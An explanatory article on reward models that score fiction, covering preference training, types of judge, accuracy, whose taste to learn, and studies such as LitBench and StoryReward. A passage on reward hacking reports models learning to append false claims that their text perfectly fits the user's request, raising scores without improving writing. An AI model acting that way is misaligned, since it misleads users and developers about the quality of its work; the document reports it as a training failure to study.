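# Reward models for creative writing and the difficulty of rewarding originality

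## What is a reward model, and how does one score a story?

A reward model is a program that gives a text a score, or picks the better of two texts, in place of a human judge. Developers of language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) use reward models late in training. The language model writes, the reward model scores the result, and a training procedure adjusts the language model so that its next attempts score higher. Developers first used this method for tasks such as summarising articles and following instructions, and they now also use it for stories and poems.

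Fiction is harder to judge because readers want originality as well as polish. A judge can find polish, meaning fluent sentences, a tidy structure and some ornament, in the text. Originality is a worthwhile departure from what other people have already written, so measuring it requires information from outside the story.

### Why a story needs a learned judge

A computer can mark arithmetic by comparing the answer with the known one, check a program by running it against a set of tests, and verify a formal proof by checking that each line follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the resulting reward as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise. Rewards of this kind drove much of the progress of language models in mathematics and coding.

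The prompt "In 50 words or fewer, write a story with a twist ending" has no single correct answer, since it can inspire any number of valid stories. A program can check the word count but little else. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of paired stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, prints two people's answers. In one, a woman draws back velvet curtains, sings to thunderous applause and bows, then pours out shampoo in the last line, which reveals that she was in the shower all along. In the other, Satan defeats God after years of fighting, and God's blood ends up on the walls of a white room in an asylum. Reddit's readers gave the first story more upvotes.

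Expert readers could judge such stories by hand, but training requires judgements far faster than people can make them, so a learned judge stands in for the reader. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained small story-writing models on about 90,000 prompts in each main run. For each prompt, a judge compared two new stories in both orders, which comes to about 180,000 verdicts per run.

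### From preference pairs to a score

The standard recipe, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers then collect people's preferences, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to score well on the reward model. The language model being trained in this last step is called the policy.

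A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two texts that answer the same prompt and a label for which one was preferred. The labels can come from paid annotators, professional writers or, as in *LitBench*, votes that readers cast for other reasons. Rankings are an efficient source, because a person who puts nine texts in order provides a label for each of the 36 pairs they form.

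To build the most common kind of reward model, developers take an existing language model and attach a small extra layer. The language model reads the prompt and the story and condenses them into a long list of numbers. The extra layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which leaves a single number, the score. Before training, that number means nothing. Training gives it a meaning through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one text is preferred:

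P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two texts. Suppose an early version of the reward model gives the singer a 2 and the asylum a 1. The difference is 1, which the formula converts to a 73% probability that a reader prefers the singer. The training loss measures how badly a prediction missed, and it equals the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. The label records that readers preferred the singer, so the loss is −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If readers had preferred the asylum, the loss would have been −ln(0.27), or 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights, pair after pair, to lower the average loss. This raises the preferred text's score relative to the other's, and the correction is largest when the model gave the preferred text a low probability.

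The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a score of 2 does not measure literary merit, and the training data never directly compare stories written for different prompts. The formula also does not account for how strongly readers feel or what kinds of readers they are. If 73 readers in 100 prefer the singer story, the fitted gap is near 1 whether the other 27 barely minded it or hated it. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation of human preferences, which seems about right.

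### Three kinds of judge

The model just described is a scalar reward model, which outputs one number per text and no explanation of the score. Running it takes relatively little computation, since scoring sixteen stories takes sixteen readings, whereas comparing every story with every other would take 120 comparisons. Most of the work comes earlier, in collecting the preference pairs and fitting the model, though the fitting can be modest. Fein and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight graphics processors, in three hours for a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and up to a day for one with eight billion.

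A generative reward model writes its verdict as text. The simplest kind reads two stories and prints "A" or "B", which takes little more compute than reading them. But the order of the stories can affect the verdict. When Jia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce example verdicts, it gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. Developers therefore often run each comparison twice with the order swapped, which doubles the compute.

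Other generative reward models write out their reasoning before the verdict. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, built one at Alibaba from more than 4,000 story pairs labelled by professional screenwriters. The screenwriters had recorded which story was better but not why. So the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial language model, analyse each pair in both orders, and kept the roughly 1,400 pairs on which both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. They first trained their own model to imitate these analyses, so the reasons it learned to give came from Gemini rather than the screenwriters. In a second round of training, the model received +1 for each verdict that matched the label and −1 for each that did not. This round used the remaining pairs and further pairs on which several commercial models had agreed.

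Reasoning makes each answer longer, and so slower and more expensive to produce, and a length limit can cut the answer off before the verdict. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a language model for Indian languages, the developers capped their judge's output at 4,096 tokens (word fragments). This cut off some answers before the verdict and lowered the judge's score on a general test of judging from 88.3 to 83.7.

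An LLM judge needs no special training. The developer prompts a general language model with instructions, the writing prompt and the texts. In one of their prompts, Fein and colleagues listed imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight as the qualities to compare. The developer saves on training but spends more on use, since every judgement is a call to a large model. *POLARIS* (2026), a project to train small models to write long stories, uses a leading commercial-grade model as a judge at every training step. The judge fills in a detailed rubric, with a score for each dimension of the story and evidence from the text. The project's developers object that trained reward models reduce writing quality to one number and need their own training pipeline.

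### What accuracy measures

Researchers compare judges by accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which a judge picks the text that people picked. Guessing gives 50%, so a judge at 75% is halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. Scores also vary by chance, and they vary more on smaller tests. On 500 pairs, guessing will score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of tests.

No kind of judge is the most accurate on every test. On the *LitBench* test of 2,480 pairs, Fein and colleagues' best scalar and verdict-only judges both reached 78% accuracy. Their judge that reasoned first reached 72%, and the best prompted judge they tried, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, reached 73%. Li and colleagues found almost the opposite order on 500 pairs labelled by screenwriters. Their reasoning judge reached 68.3%, two prompted commercial models reached 60% and 62%, and a scalar model reached 54.1%,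 which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

How the judges learned to reason may explain part of the conflict. The reasoning judge in *LitBench* only imitated explanations written by another model, while the Alibaba judge was later also rewarded for correct verdicts. Raychev and colleagues tried both methods on the same four-billion-parameter model. Imitation raised the model's agreement with a larger reward model's labels from 60.0% to 64.7%, and rewarding correct verdicts raised it to 83.2%. These figures don't directly measure agreement with people.

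That caveat applies more widely, because accuracy always measures agreement with a particular label. The 78% in *LitBench* measures how often a reward model predicted which of two stories got more upvotes, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, posting time and an author's reputation can all affect votes. They filtered their pairs to reduce these effects, but the labels still come from votes. Their best reward model scored between 47% and 67% on five other tests of writing quality, which were built largely from machine-written text and edited drafts. On three of the five, it did no better than chance.

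That collapse may have occurred because upvotes and the other tests' labels measure different things, or because a judge fitted to human-written stories becomes less reliable on machine-written ones. Either explanation would weaken the case for treating 78% as a measure of literary judgement. The second would be worse for training, where every text the judge scores comes from a machine. Even a perfect score would not establish literary judgement, since expert and lay readers often disagree about the same story.

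### Putting the judge to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which leaves the writing model unchanged. The writing model generates N texts, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This requires generating N times as much text. A judge that only compares pairs can also choose the best text by running a tournament. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model wrote eight responses to each creative-writing prompt and a pairwise judge picked a winner over several rounds.

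Reinforcement learning changes the writing model itself, which is called the policy. The policy writes texts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the word choices in high-scoring texts more probable and those in low-scoring texts less probable, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Many of the story-writing projects use a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several texts for one prompt and each is rated against the group's average. A pairwise judge gives no score to average, so Li and colleagues used a method from Jia and colleagues. They picked one story from the group at random for comparison, then gave +1 to every story the judge preferred to it and −1 to the rest.

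Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate scoring model. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, but replaces each score with a measure of how much more probable the text has become under the policy than under a frozen reference model. Training then makes preferred texts more probable and rejected ones less so. The pairs can come from a fixed collection with human labels. In the online version, which Raychev and colleagues used, the policy keeps writing new pairs and a reward model labels them, so this version still needs a separate scoring model.

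All of these methods favour whatever scores well, regardless of why. This allows reward hacking, which means raising the judge's score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Jia and colleagues describe an example from creative writing. Models trained on human preferences often append a long explanation of how perfectly their text meets the user's request, even when it doesn't. Presumably the reward model had learned from pairs in which the better answer did fit the request, and claiming to fit it also raised the score. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the writing model needs no notion of cheating. Some of its drafts happened to include the claim, those drafts scored higher, and training made the claim more common.

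The risk grows during training because the policy's texts drift away from the ones used to fit the reward model, whose scores become less reliable as the policy is trained further to raise them. *POLARIS* lists this staleness among the drawbacks of trained reward models. Developers can't detect the problem from the score, which can keep rising even if the stories don't improve. Raychev and colleagues checked for it with a second, larger judge that they didn't use to train the policies. But the smaller judges used in training had learned from the larger judge's labels, and the larger judge had learned from Reddit votes, so a weakness they shared could go unnoticed until a person read the stories.

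## Whose judgement of fiction should a reward model learn?

A reward model predicts the taste of whoever labelled its training pairs. A high score means that screenwriters would probably like the story if screenwriters labelled the pairs, or that it would probably get upvotes if Reddit readers did. More data and a larger model make the prediction more accurate, but it is still a prediction of that group's taste. The choice of labellers matters because readers' tastes differ. In one experiment, expert and lay readers ranked human and machine fiction in opposite orders.

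### The consensual assessment technique

Psychologists who study creativity had to choose judges long before language models existed. They most often use the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. Experts in a field each rate a set of works without conferring or using a scoring guide, and the researcher measures how closely their ratings agree before combining them. The technique rests on the claim that the most valid measure of a work's creativity is the collective judgement of experts in its field (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023, *Art or Artifice?*).

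Chakrabarty and colleagues also relied on experts, but gave them criteria. They asked eight people with training or publications in fiction, including professors of creative writing and a screenwriter, how they would recognise creativity in a story. They grouped the 126 answers into 14 yes-or-no tests under four headings from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, an older psychological test. Five tests concern fluency, including whether the ending feels earned. Three concern flexibility, including whether the plot's turns are both surprising and appropriate. Three concern originality, including whether the story avoids cliché, and three concern elaboration, including whether it has a subtext. A story's score is the number of tests it passes.

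The team then took twelve stories from *The New Yorker*, by writers including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story of similar length from a one-sentence summary of each plot. Ten new experts (teachers of writing, literary agents and writers with master's degrees) judged the 48 stories, three experts to a story, without knowing who had written them. The magazine's stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%. The gap was widest on subtext, where the magazine's stories passed 89% of the time and no model's stories passed more than 11% of the time.

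Those pass rates describe models from 2023, which several newer generations have since replaced. The study's design also favoured the magazine's stories. Each model had to work from a summary of someone else's plot, then expand its draft up to twenty times until it reached the required length. The eight experts who proposed the criteria had refined them while reading a sample story, which also came from *The New Yorker*.

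The evidence about the judges is less dated. Chakrabarty and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa to measure agreement, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.41 across the 14 tests. If yes and no were equally common answers, two experts would give the same answer about 70% of the time, so a reward model that matched an expert on 70% of such questions would do about as well as a second expert.

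The experts agreed least (0.27) on whether a story was coherent and whether it balanced scene with summary. They agreed most (0.66) on whether it had a subtext and whether a reader would take an original idea from it. One might have expected them to agree more on craft than on originality, which seems more a matter of taste.

The experts' counts of how many tests each story passed had a correlation of 0.69, which is strong. But experts can easily agree that a Murakami story is better than one by GPT-3.5. A judge used in training usually compares several drafts by one model, and experts would presumably agree less about those.

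Chakrabarty and colleagues also prompted three language models to apply the tests, and the models' verdicts had almost no correlation with the experts'. That result is now dated, but progress by this measure has been modest. In 2026, the commercial models that Li and colleagues prompted agreed with screenwriters on only 60% to 62% of pairs.

### Experts, lay readers and language models on the same stories

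*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of possible labellers. The researchers asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of at most five sentences, each around three cue words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", while avoiding the obvious plot. Two experts and three LLM judges (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) rated all 431 usable stories, and 96 lay readers rated 273 of them, five to a story. The ratings were out of 5, and the judges also guessed whether a person or a machine had written each story.

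| Judges | Creativity, human stories | Creativity, machine stories | Authorship guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The experts preferred the human stories by 1.25 points, and the lay readers preferred the machine stories by about as much. The LLM judges preferred the machine stories even more strongly. A developer who used lay readers or LLM judges in place of the experts would train a policy towards writing that the experts consider worse.

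Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked for features of the stories that predicted the ratings. The best predictor of a high expert rating was semantic diversity, meaning how far a story's content was from that of the other stories written for the same three words. Lay readers and LLM judges instead gave higher ratings to stories that resembled the others, and their ratings rose most with the number of different words in a story. Experts were very likely rewarding originality, while lay readers and LLM judges were rewarding polish.

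That reading is uncertain for two reasons. The machine stories were wordier and more alike than the human ones, and the analysis did not control for whether a person or a machine wrote each story. Any group that preferred the machine stories, for whatever reason, would therefore have appeared to like large vocabularies and familiar content. The experts may also have marked stories down because they recognised them as machine-written.

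The experts' training may matter less than it seems. The two experts, psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing, had read all 431 stories, whereas each lay reader saw about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurs 33 times in the machine stories, while no five-word phrase occurs more than twice in the human ones. Someone who read every story would surely have grown tired of the phrase, but a reader of 14 might have found it atmospheric. If this explains part of the split between experts and lay readers, a developer could make lay readers better judges of originality by showing them more of the model's output.

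Agreement among the judges isn't enough to decide which group to trust, because judges can share a poor standard. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the stories rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 for lay readers and from 0.62 to 0.90 for the experts, depending on which quality they were rating. For the LLM judges' ratings of the stories, it was at least 0.86. The language models were the best of the three panels by the consensual technique's own check, but a researcher would still need a separate reason to think their shared standard is a good one.

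### Lay readers and machine poems

Lay readers have shown a similar preference in poetry. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) took five lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and compared them with the first five poems ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in each poet's style. People who tried to tell the two apart did slightly worse than chance. Others rated a selection of the poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality, and tended to prefer ChatGPT's. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery attribute the preference to the machine poems being easier to understand, since they conveyed a mood or theme at once. Participants more often complained that a human poem "doesn't make sense".

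The computer scientist Ernest Davis read the whole collection and replied in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He found hardly an original thought, metaphor or phrase in ChatGPT's fifty poems. One was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, all but two were in a plain alternating metre, and 42 consisted of four-line stanzas, nearly all with one of two simple rhyme schemes. A rule based only on stanza and rhyme separates human from machine poems with about 88% accuracy. So the poems were easy to tell apart, but the participants didn't know what to look for.

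The charge of banality is the opinion of one reader, Davis, who knew which poems were ChatGPT's, though anyone can check the count of metres and rhymes. The copied lines are more telling. Another of ChatGPT's poems opened with an entire stanza by Emily Dickinson. A reader who doesn't know Dickinson's poem can't mark the copy down for unoriginality, and a reward model trained on that reader's ratings would learn to treat the stanza as original.

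Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation of the preference and allows that liking a cheerful, shallow poem may be reasonable. Davis also suspects that human poets with more popular appeal, such as Rudyard Kipling or Dorothy Parker, would have fared better.

The gap between critics and other readers is not new. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), I. A. Richards described giving students thirteen poems without the poets' names. In George Orwell's account of the results, which Davis quotes, students gave a good deal of praise to a poem by Alfred Noyes that Orwell thought bombastic, and one student felt only disgust at a sonnet by John Donne.

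### The August 2026 reader study

*Bot or not*, a more recent study of lay readers by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. For each kind of story, half of the readers were told that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had. ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). In follow-up studies, about 900 people read one story of each kind and did no better than chance at telling which was which. Participants who claimed expertise in AI did better than the rest, but those who claimed expertise in fiction did not.

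With 1,682 readers, the averages for these six stories are fairly precise. But three human and three machine stories are a tiny sample of each kind of fiction, and three better human stories could easily have reversed the 6% gap. The study offers some evidence that lay readers find machine fiction better, and stronger evidence that they no longer find it obviously worse.

Readers also rated a story higher if they believed a person had written it, whoever the real author was. PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes the same bias across sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. A developer should therefore hide the author from labellers, or the reward model may learn to penalise writing that looks machine-made. Hiding the name won't always be enough, since the experts in the cue-word study identified the author 94% of the time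 anyway.

### Experts, readers or the user?

The best argument for experts is that they have read enough to notice when a story repeats other stories. But expert labels are expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $80 for each session in which an expert judged and ranked four stories. Each ranking gives six preference pairs, so their 36 sessions produced 216 pairs at about $13 each. A session that asked only for the ranking would cost less, but probably still too much to label hundreds of thousands of pairs.

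Experts' verdicts are also open to dispute. In 2026, readers online alleged that three of the five winning entries in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize were AI-generated, and a detection tool's results supported them. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that a check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. The allegations are unproven and concern the stories' authorship, not their quality. Either a professional jury chose machine prose over human competitors, or confident readers mistook human prose for a machine's. In both cases, a developer can't assume that a list of prizewinners is a clean sample of the best human writing.

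The argument for learning from ordinary readers is that most fiction is written for them. If they enjoy a clear, warm story more than a difficult one, it isn't obvious that a reward model should be trained on experts' preferences instead. Ordinary readers' votes are also plentiful, which is why *LitBench* could use votes from Reddit. The preference for machine stories extends beyond people who are paid to take surveys. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence asked blog readers to rate eight stories of about 350 words, some by award-winning authors and some by AI, and they preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*.

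Readers give up nothing when they vote, so how much money or time they will give up for a story may be a better guide to what they value. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the first half of a story, then asked how much of their participation fee they would give up, or how long they would spend on a dull transcription task, to read the rest. Sales are a cruder measure, and they seem to conflict with the blind ratings. Holloway, in *News Summary*, mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which those with signs of AI generation sold less. But buyers see the cover, the author's name and the reviews before they read much of the prose, so low sales may have little to do with the writing.

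A third possibility is to learn what each user likes. A chatbot usually writes for one person at a time, and a parent who wants a bedtime story need not care what a literary agent would think of it. Pooling everyone's labels can also erase important differences between readers. In the cue-word study, an equal mix of expert and lay ratings gives the human stories 3.02 and the machine stories 2.99. A reward model fitted to that mix would score the two as about equally creative, although neither group thought they were. Separate reward models, or one that takes the reader's identity into account, would avoid this, but a single user supplies few labels.

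Individual users also can't easily notice repetition across users. A thousand people could each enjoy a story set in the heart of a bustling city without knowing that the other 999 had received one too. To reward originality, a developer needs at least some labels from people who have read many of the model's stories, regardless of whose taste the developer chooses to serve.

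## What does a reward model learn from readers' votes?

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, one person posts an idea for a story, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. The forum has accumulated more than a million stories and a free supply of votes. But voters don't give reasons, and Li and colleagues object to reward models such as *LitBench*'s because the models output a score or a preference and can't explain why one story is better. Voters also weren't asked to read two stories and pick the better one, so Fein and colleagues had to decide which differences in votes to count as preferences before they could train *LitBench*'s models.

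### From upvotes to preference pairs

*LitBench* pairs stories written for the same prompt and labels the one with more upvotes as preferred. Fein and colleagues first removed stories shorter than 50 words or longer than 2,048 tokens, and stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, because a few stray votes could change their order. They then dropped any pair in which the winner led by less than 25%. The lowest winning total in the test set is 14 upvotes, so a lead of four votes can determine the label.

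The team also kept a pair only if the winning story was posted later, because a story posted soon after the prompt has longer to collect votes than one posted the next day and may win on exposure alone. They borrowed this rule from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a collection of Reddit questions and replies. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), that dataset counts a comment as preferred only if it has more votes and has not been visible for longer. The rule removes the advantage of posting early, but a late story can still overtake an early one because its author has followers on the forum.

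The last problem was length, because the longer story had won 65% of the remaining pairs and a reward model could have matched that accuracy by always choosing the longer story. The team removed pairs until the longer and shorter stories won about equally often at any given difference in length. This left 43,827 training pairs, all from before 2023, and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

To check the filters, Fein and colleagues trained small reward models on much larger, less filtered collections. Without the timing rule, a model trained on 395,000 pairs levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test set. With the timing rule but no balancing of lengths, a model trained on about a million pairs levelled off at 70%, and it usually chose the longer story. The filters removed something that a reward model would otherwise have learned. But the test pairs had passed through the same filters, so a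 model that relied on length was bound to do badly on them. The experiment doesn't show that the signal remaining after filtering is literary quality.

### How much training on votes adds

Training on the votes made a large difference to small models. A Llama model with eight billion parameters agreed with the votes on 58% of the test pairs when it was only prompted to judge. The Bradley–Terry reward model, which started from a Llama model of that size, reached 78%. The commercial models, which are far larger, fell in between when prompted, with GPT-4.1 at 70% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 73%. Newer models may do better.

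Fein and colleagues gave the prompted judges a fair chance by showing them each pair in both orders, trying six prompts on 500 separate pairs, and keeping the most accurate prompt for each family of models. In three of the six prompts, they asked outright which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, so some of the judges' accuracy may come from predicting what Reddit users like, which is a different skill from judging fiction.

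Written reasoning made the trained generative model less accurate, though larger reasoning models did better, reaching 74%. The version that gave only a verdict was about as accurate with one billion parameters as with seven or eight. Fein and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to judgments of narrative quality. A simpler possibility is that the reasoning model was copying a weaker judge, since the explanations it imitated came from GPT-4.1.

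### What the votes reward

Fein and colleagues argue that although upvotes are noisy, their pairs reflect the quality of the writing. They read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. In one winning story, a tyrant queen wins over her opponents by absurd politeness instead of war. Many losing stories felt dry, and some were confusing, for instance because they had too many characters for their length. Bad grammar was seldom the problem.

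They also applied a method from *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026). A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, reduces the difference between two stories to a handful of features, and a language model describes each feature. A simple formula then weights the features to predict the winner. On *LitBench*, protagonists who reflect on their feelings had the largest positive weight (0.178). Stories that draw attention to being stories, witty or dark dialogue, and warm families also had positive weights. Long passages of world-building and vivid descriptions of pain or illness had negative weights, and first-person narration had the most negative weight (−0.288).

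Fein and colleagues take these features as evidence that the votes capture aspects of good writing. Some do look like craft, since most writing teachers would warn a student against pages of world-building. But first-person narration isn't a flaw, and a fondness for warm families is a matter of taste. A policy trained against such a reward model could learn to avoid the first person even where a story needs it. The voters may have been responding to something else that accompanies these features, but as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the preference. The formula also leaves a lot unexplained. It predicted 61.2% of held-out pairs, 11 points better than guessing, while the full reward model was 28 points better than guessing.

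Some of what a reward model learns from Reddit is specific to Reddit. Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven collections of preferences, including one of Reddit advice threads. In those threads, replies in informal language won 7 percentage points more often than others of the same length, and replies that made a joke won 3 points more often. Annotators for two of the other collections disliked both informal language and jokes. The humour among *LitBench*'s winners suggests a taste similar to that in the advice threads, although advice differs from fiction. In the first version of their paper, Fein and colleagues noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that *LitBench* reflects the consensus of those groups.

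*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later tested how much of the signal in these votes is spurious. The researchers trained a Llama model of the same size on the text and votes of stories from r/WritingPrompts. The model had a 0.79 chance of scoring a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They then corrected for 70 features that predict votes but concern a story's circumstances rather than its quality, such as the time of posting. This lowered the chance by 0.05, and they estimate that it would fall to 0.73 if they found and corrected for the rest.

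On those figures, about a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing came from circumstances, and the rest remained after the correction. This is a better result for votes than a sceptic would have predicted, but the remainder may not reflect literary merit, since the correction wouldn't remove the effect of readers' shared liking for punchlines.

Spangher and colleagues also asked how much of the voters' taste anyone can put into words. They had language models propose criteria for a good story, such as whether the rhythm holds when someone reads it aloud and whether small tensions keep the reader going. With 144 criteria, the score reached only 0.665. They conclude that written criteria capture 57% of the predictable taste in crowd-rated stories. That figure treats the uncorrected 0.79 as the total. If the right total is 0.73, the criteria capture up to 72%. For experts' best-of lists,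 the criteria captured everything the trained model could predict.

A reward model fitted to votes learns something that a rubric leaves out, and this helps in choosing between stories. When the reward model and the rubric ranked different stories first, the voters' winner was the reward model's top story 1.5 times as often as the rubric's. Two annotators read texts that the reward model rated highly and the rubric did not, drawn from all the fields in the study, from patents to jokes. They most often noticed clear writing and twists. In about a fifth of the texts, they noticed qualities that depend on comparison with other texts, chiefly novelty.

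That last finding is mildly encouraging for rewarding originality. A model trained on tens of thousands of stories from one forum could learn which ideas its readers have seen too often. But it would learn only what was stale on r/WritingPrompts up to the date of the last training story, so it would miss ideas that have become stale since, including any that a policy begins to repeat during training.

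### From amateur stories to machine prose

Every label in *LitBench* compares two stories posted by the forum's members, most of them presumably amateurs. Fein and colleagues tested whether their model's preferences also match people's on machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the Llama-based reward model ranked them. The team showed the highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt to 46 crowd-workers in the United States and Britain, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The crowd-workers chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. In the paper's first version, the team also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at the same task.

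This is weak evidence that the reward model generalises to machine-written stories, though Fein and colleagues regard it as confirmation. Each pair had the widest gap in score that 64 stories could provide, and readers still preferred the lowest-scoring story 44% of the time. The study collected between 400 and 520 judgements, which would give a margin of error of four or five percentage points either way if they were all independent. They aren't, because about a dozen people judged each pair, so the true margin is wider and may well include 50%. Readers disagree with one another, so even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would score well below 100%. But training a policy requires finer distinctions than the one tested here, since most of the drafts that a judge compares will lie between the best and the worst.

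Movva and colleagues point out that preference data can only measure a liking for features that differ between the two texts in a pair, which helps to explain the drop from 78%. The forum's writers differ in whether they confuse the reader, how many characters they introduce and whether they manage a twist. Sixteen drafts by one language model probably differ much less in these ways. They also share habits that the forum's writers lack. A reward model can't learn from the forum's stories that readers are sick of "in the heart of the", because the phrase rarely appears in them. A judge could therefore rank the forum's stories well but have little basis for comparing a policy's drafts, which would fit its chance-level results on three of the five tests built largely from machine text.

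### Adding machine stories to the training data

The obvious remedy is to include machine-written stories in the preference pairs. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University, does this and also introduces StoryRMB, a benchmark of 1,133 prompts with four stories each. A judge has to pick the best of the four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

For 509 of the prompts, one story came from r/WritingPrompts and language models wrote the other three. The team presumed that the human story was the best and asked annotators, who were English students, to confirm it. The team dropped another 91 prompts on which the annotators were unsure. For the remaining 624 prompts, language models wrote all four stories and four other language models ranked them. Where the rankings broadly agreed, the annotators checked the result, and the team kept the models' order if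 an annotator couldn't decide. On the 230 prompts where the rankings conflicted, the annotators ranked the stories themselves. People ranked the stories without a proposed answer on only a fifth of the benchmark. Annotators who see a proposed answer may be inclined to accept it, so the labels are probably closer to the team's assumptions and the models' preferences than independent labels would have been.

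Of the existing judges that Xia and colleagues tested, GPT-4o did best, picking the best story 66.3% of the time, followed by Grok 3 at 62.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 56.8%. Seven general-purpose scalar reward models scored between 15% and 50%, and three of them fell below the 25% expected from random choice. A reward model fitted to professional writers' edits scored 24%. The existing judges did much worse on prompts where the human story was the right answer, and Xia and colleagues conclude that these judges tend to favour machine prose.

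The team then trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on nearly 94,000 pairs from four sources.

| Source | Pairs (approx.) | Preferred story | Rejected story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readership on Douban, a Chinese website | 6,000 | Human story with more readers | Similar human story with fewer readers |
| Rewriting | 30,000 | Human story | A language model's rewrite of it |
| Continuation | 10,000 | Machine story based on a human original | Machine story written without the original |
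| Machine stories only | 48,000 | Story that a language model preferred, or that a larger model wrote | The other machine story |

Only about 6% of these pairs record what readers did. Most of the others rest on an assumption, either that a human story is better than a machine's rewrite of it or that a larger model writes better than a smaller one. The team checked the assumptions behind the rewriting and continuation pairs on 20 samples of each.

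In the rewriting pairs, the rewrite always counts as the rejected story. The team meant the rewrites to be worse, and many of the instructions given to the language model would have that effect, such as changing the ending or the emotional tone. But one instruction was to make plain narration more evocative, poetic and rhythmical, and another was to add inner conflict. These pairs therefore train StoryReward to treat extra ornament as a fault. This could be a useful correction for judges that overrate polish, but it would also penalise any rewrite that improved on the original.

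Xia and colleagues first tried a simpler design that paired human stories directly with machine stories. The resulting model scored below 30% on StoryRMB, barely better than guessing. They suspect that it had learned to recognise machine writing from superficial signs. That skill is useless for choosing among four machine stories, which is what a judge must do when it is used to train a policy.

StoryReward reached 75.0% accuracy when built on Qwen3-8B, an open model that scored 53.5% when only prompted. Built on a Llama model of the same size, it reached only 61.4%. Readers' choices seem to have contributed little to StoryReward's overall accuracy. Replacing the Douban pairs with machine-made ones lowered it to 73.9%, whereas replacing the rewriting pairs lowered it to 69.9%. On the prompts where creativity most distinguished the best story, replacing the Douban pairs lowered accuracy from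 78.8% to 70.4%. But replacing either of the other two human-based sources lowered it at least as much on those prompts, so the loss was not specific to readers' choices.

Xia and colleagues also used StoryReward for best-of-N selection. A larger Llama model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and annotators ranked all 16. Compared with each of five general-purpose reward models, the Qwen version of StoryReward picked the higher-ranked story in 68% to 75% of cases and the lower-ranked one in 14% to 26%. In the rest, both picked the same story. This is better evidence than the benchmark score, because people ranked ordinary drafts by a single model. But the five rivals were weak, all scoring below 50% on StoryRMB, and the comparison did not include GPT-4o, so it gives little idea of how much StoryReward improves on a stronger judge or on a draft chosen at random.

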